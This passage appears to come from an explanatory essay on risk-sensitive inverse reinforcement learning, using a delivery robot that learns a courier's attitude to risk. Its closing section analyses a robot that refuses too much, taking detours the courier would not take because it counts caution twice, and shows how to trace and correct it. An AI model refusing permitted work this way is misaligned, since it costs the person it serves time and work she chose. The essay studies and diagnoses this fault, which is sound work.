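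The paper proves that for normal distributions, the two variances add before the penalty applies. Suppose chance gives the result a standard deviation of 2 and ignorance adds one of 1. The pooled standard deviation is √(4 + 1), or about 2.24, and CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.1 deducts 1.755 times that, or 3.9. Without ignorance the deduction would be 3.5, so the learner's doubt adds only 0.4. Without chance variation, the same doubt would add 1.8. A single aversion therefore gives ignorance less weight when outcomes are already unpredictable. The composite rule always deducts the full 1.8 for ignorance, for a total of 5.3 in this example.

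The researchers tested the method with each part removed. In a currency task, the system had to exchange 100 units before a deadline at a rate that moved at random, and in a medical task it had to choose drug doses for simulated HIV patients. The figures come from the version that uses CVaR, and higher scores are better:

| | Currency: worst tenth | Currency: average | HIV: worst tenth | HIV: average |
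|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| One model, so averse to chance only | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| No risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |

In the currency task, nearly all the protection came from aversion to chance, which lowered the average by about 21 points. In the HIV task, caution seemed to raise both figures, though the scores of the reduced versions varied widely between training runs. On robot-control benchmarks that involved no chance, removing the risk aversion often made training diverge, so its role there was to keep the policy close to the data.

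CODAC, an older system that handles the two problems with separate techniques, did slightly better than the single-aversion method in the worst tenth of currency runs (67.6) and much worse in the HIV task (26.7). The single-aversion method also did worse than several risk-neutral methods on robot data that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. The researchers tuned its settings by trying them in the real task. A delivery robot could be tuned this way only by exposing its customers to settings that might work badly.

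The paper identifies its method's main limitation as treating all uncertainty alike, whatever the source. It notes that composite measures such as SENTINEL's would let a designer adjust each aversion separately, which might matter if the system estimates one of the uncertainties badly. When a courier is involved, separate adjustment matters even if both estimates are good. Suppose the designer lowers the single tail fraction from 0.2 to 0.1 because the robot knows little about stains. On a 5% day with ordinary parcels, when the robot knows that damage is worth 20 minutes, it now values the shortcut at 14 minutes instead of 9 and drives round, although the courier would have taken the shortcut.

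### A choice with no chance in it

Separate settings for the damage penalty and the tail fraction are useful only if the robot can estimate the courier's value for each. Her choices between the usual routes determine only the ratio of the two, no matter how many such days the robot observes. Her choices on a different kind of day can let the robot estimate each value separately.

Suppose the yard is certain to damage the parcel and the only other route takes 30 minutes. The courier, who counts damage as 20 minutes, counts the 4-minute shortcut through the yard as 24 and takes it. The risk-neutral person, who counts damage as 100 minutes, counts the shortcut as 104 and takes the detour. Lazzati and Metelli proved that attitude to risk doesn't affect choices when outcomes are certain, so this one choice can distinguish the two people even though years of ordinary deliveries could not.

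The longer detour matters as much as the certainty. With the usual 12-minute detour, both people would go round. If the detour took 30 minutes but the chance of damage were only 25%, they would count the shortcut as 24 and 29 minutes, and both would take it.

Further choices narrow the answer. The courier accepts damage that is sure to happen rather than take a 30-minute detour, so her penalty for damage is less than 26 minutes. If she then prefers a 22-minute detour to the damage, the penalty is more than 18 minutes. Because she switches at 8% on ordinary days, the penalty in minutes is 100 times her tail fraction, so her tail fraction lies between 0.18 and 0.26.

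Ordinary work includes choices with certain outcomes, such as whether to spend an hour repacking a parcel that will otherwise break. A record of those choices would be enough, so nobody needs to damage parcels on purpose. The robot could also ask the person it learns from what she would do, although people may take less care over a hypothetical choice than a real one.

This experiment does not distinguish a risk-averse courier from the risk-neutral one who knows that the sensors miss most of the forklifts. Both rate damage as equivalent to 20 minutes and take the shortcut when damage is certain, so the robot still needs the accident record to tell which kind of courier it is learning from. The experiment also assumes that damage is equally bad however it happens. A courier who would feel worse about breaking a parcel knowingly than by accident would give a misleadingly high figure.

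### Choosing what to ask

With only two candidates, a designer can find a good question by hand. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, by Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, automates the search when there are more candidates. Each candidate combines a cost for every outcome with a risk measure. The learner sets the probabilities of the outcomes under two options, and the person picks an option. The learner then uses the answers so far to design the next question.

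Cheng and colleagues prove that for any two different candidates on the list, there is a question whose answer would differ between them. The proof requires at least three outcomes that differ in how bad they are. With only two, everyone picks the option with the lower chance of the worse outcome, so the answer reveals nothing about their attitude to risk. The ordinary yard has three (4, 12 and 24 minutes), so the requirement is easy to meet.

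After each answer, the learner lowers its confidence in a candidate according to how much that candidate would have lost by choosing as the person did. To compare questions, it multiplies the losses that two candidates would each suffer by making the other's choice. If damage is certain and the detour takes L minutes, the product for the two people in the yard is (L − 24) × (104 − L). At 30 minutes, that is 6 × 74 = 444. The product is largest at 64 minutes, where each person would lose 40 minutes by choosing as the other does. A slip is least likely to confuse the result at that length, so asking about a 64-minute detour is better than asking about a 30-minute one.

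In simulations with 36 candidates, random questions eventually identified the right one but took up to 5,000 rounds, while questions designed by this rule took far fewer. Cheng and colleagues also prove that when the costs are known, a single question can identify the right candidate if it has as many options as there are candidates and more than twice as many outcomes. For 12 candidates, that means 12 options spread over 25 outcomes, which is too much to ask a courier to work through.

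The simulated people always answered correctly, which makes any questionnaire look better than it is. A more serious weakness is that when the true attitude was missing from the list of candidates, the designed questions led the learner to settle on the nearest one, while random questions left it uncertain. Cheng and colleagues count this in favour of the designed questions. For a robot about to act on the answer, uncertainty might be more useful, because it would at least suggest that something is wrong with the list.

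A learner can also find out how a person judges risk by changing the situation they face. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extends the method that Singh and colleagues used on drivers, in which each choice rules out some of the probabilities the person might have in mind. Many choices rule out only what earlier ones already have, so the learner favours events that should lead to a choice that rules out something new. On six simulated problems, each repeated 30 times, the learner's predictions improved faster and varied less from run to run.

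The evidence from people is thin. Participants in a driving simulator followed a car that, every four seconds, either kept its speed, accelerated or slowed down. People changed their driving style between sessions, so Chen and colleagues could not compare active with ordinary learning directly. They checked whether their method would have favoured the events that turned out to be informative. In the most informative stage for one driver, it would have given acceleration a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.4 in the fixed schedule.

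In this kind of active learning, a learner that brakes more often to see how a driver reacts also changes the odds she is reacting to. Chen and colleagues assume that her view of those odds stays fixed, though they acknowledge that people adapt. Their method also inherits the single set of probabilities that covers both dislike of risk and dislike of unknown odds. Outside a simulator, it would be hard to justify braking in front of someone to measure how cautious she is.

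### A preference or a mistake

Suppose all this succeeds, and the robot has correctly estimated that the courier considers damage as bad as a 20-minute delay and that her tail fraction is 0.2. More data on her choices still won't settle whether the robot should drive round on a 10% day, as she would, or take the shortcut, which is better on average.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, give reasons for treating caution as something a person wants. They retell Hansson's story of a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of and refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he is risk-averse. The gambler replies that he is not, and that extra copies are almost worthless to him. Someone else might refuse the same swap because they dislike the gamble itself. Stefánsson and Bradley hold that these are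 different attitudes and that the second is also a desire, about how chances are distributed rather than about books. If they are right, a robot that removes the courier's tail fraction and keeps her damage penalty discards part of what she wants.

Her tail fraction is irrational under orthodox decision theory because it gives accidents more weight than their probability. The same theory also rules out a well-known pattern of choice that Allais described. Many people would give up a 10% chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million to remove a last 1% risk of getting nothing, but not to reduce an already large risk of nothing by the same one percentage point. No assignment of utilities to the prizes fits both choices. Stefánsson and Bradley think this pattern does not seem irrational, though they allow that some other departures from the theory may be irrational. Their account of risk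 attitudes is meant to cover irrational people too, so calling caution a desire does not by itself show that the robot should honour it.

The case for correction is stronger when the same choice recurs. Over 250 days, the detour takes 3,000 minutes. The shortcut takes 1,000, and with a 10% chance of damage each day, about 25 accidents add the equivalent of 500 minutes in total. In the worst fifth of such years, about 32 accidents would bring the total to roughly 1,630 minutes. So if the courier applied her own tail fraction to the year instead of the day, she would take the shortcut. She may not have noticed how the accidents average out over the year, or she may have noticed and still care about each delivery, perhaps because each parcel belongs to a different customer.

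The robot can show her the two totals and ask whether she still wants to be as cautious each day. If she changes her mind, her daily caution was a mistake by her own standards, and if she doesn't, there is a good case for treating it as a preference. Asking is more respectful than silently correcting for her caution, and safer, because a wrong correction does more harm as the yard becomes more dangerous. But people can be talked into things, and her answer may depend on whether the robot presents the totals by day or by year.

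### Checking a finished robot

A robot may refuse too much even when each of its two settings looks reasonable by itself. An engineer can trace a refusal by recalculating it with each caution switched off in turn, using recorded data rather than testing in the yard. The table shows the results for three robots from earlier sections. A value above 12 minutes means the robot takes the detour.

| Case | Both cautions on | Robot's caution off | Courier's caution off | Both off |
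|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% day, damage worth 20 or 40 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 5% day, penalty of 100 inferred by assuming she is risk-neutral | 29 | 29 | 9 | 9 |
| Yard that stains every parcel | 29 | 9 | 29 | 9 |

In the top row, switching off either caution reverses the decision, so the refusal depends on both. Only the tail fraction used to model the courier affects the decision in the middle row, and only the robot's doubt about the reward affects it in the stains example.

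The engineer then compares the refusals with the courier's own choices under the same conditions, using only trips logged as her choice with both routes open. On a 5% day she takes the shortcut. This suggests that the robot in the middle row, which has no doubt about her reward, is double counting. The choice with certain damage would confirm it. The engineer can't make this comparison for the stained yard because the courier has never faced it.

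When the robot refuses wholly or partly because it is unsure about the reward, it should ask her. In the top row, knowing the answer would save an average of 2.4 minutes a trip by her own valuation (9.6 instead of 12), so a one-minute question would, on average, save more time than it takes on the first trip. For the stains, one answer would replace a guess that the robot could never improve by watching her in an unstained yard.

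The comparison has to include the trips the robot accepts, because checking only refusals would miss a robot that dismisses a justified fear and accepts the trip.

The check will still miss some errors. A robot that has recorded the courier's dislike of risk as a dislike of damage, and plans with plain averages, will match her choices on every ordinary delivery and go wrong only on a new task. The check will also miss a danger that neither the courier nor the robot has detected, because their choices will agree. When their choices differ, one of them may have information the other lacks, so the engineer should find out why before changing a setting.
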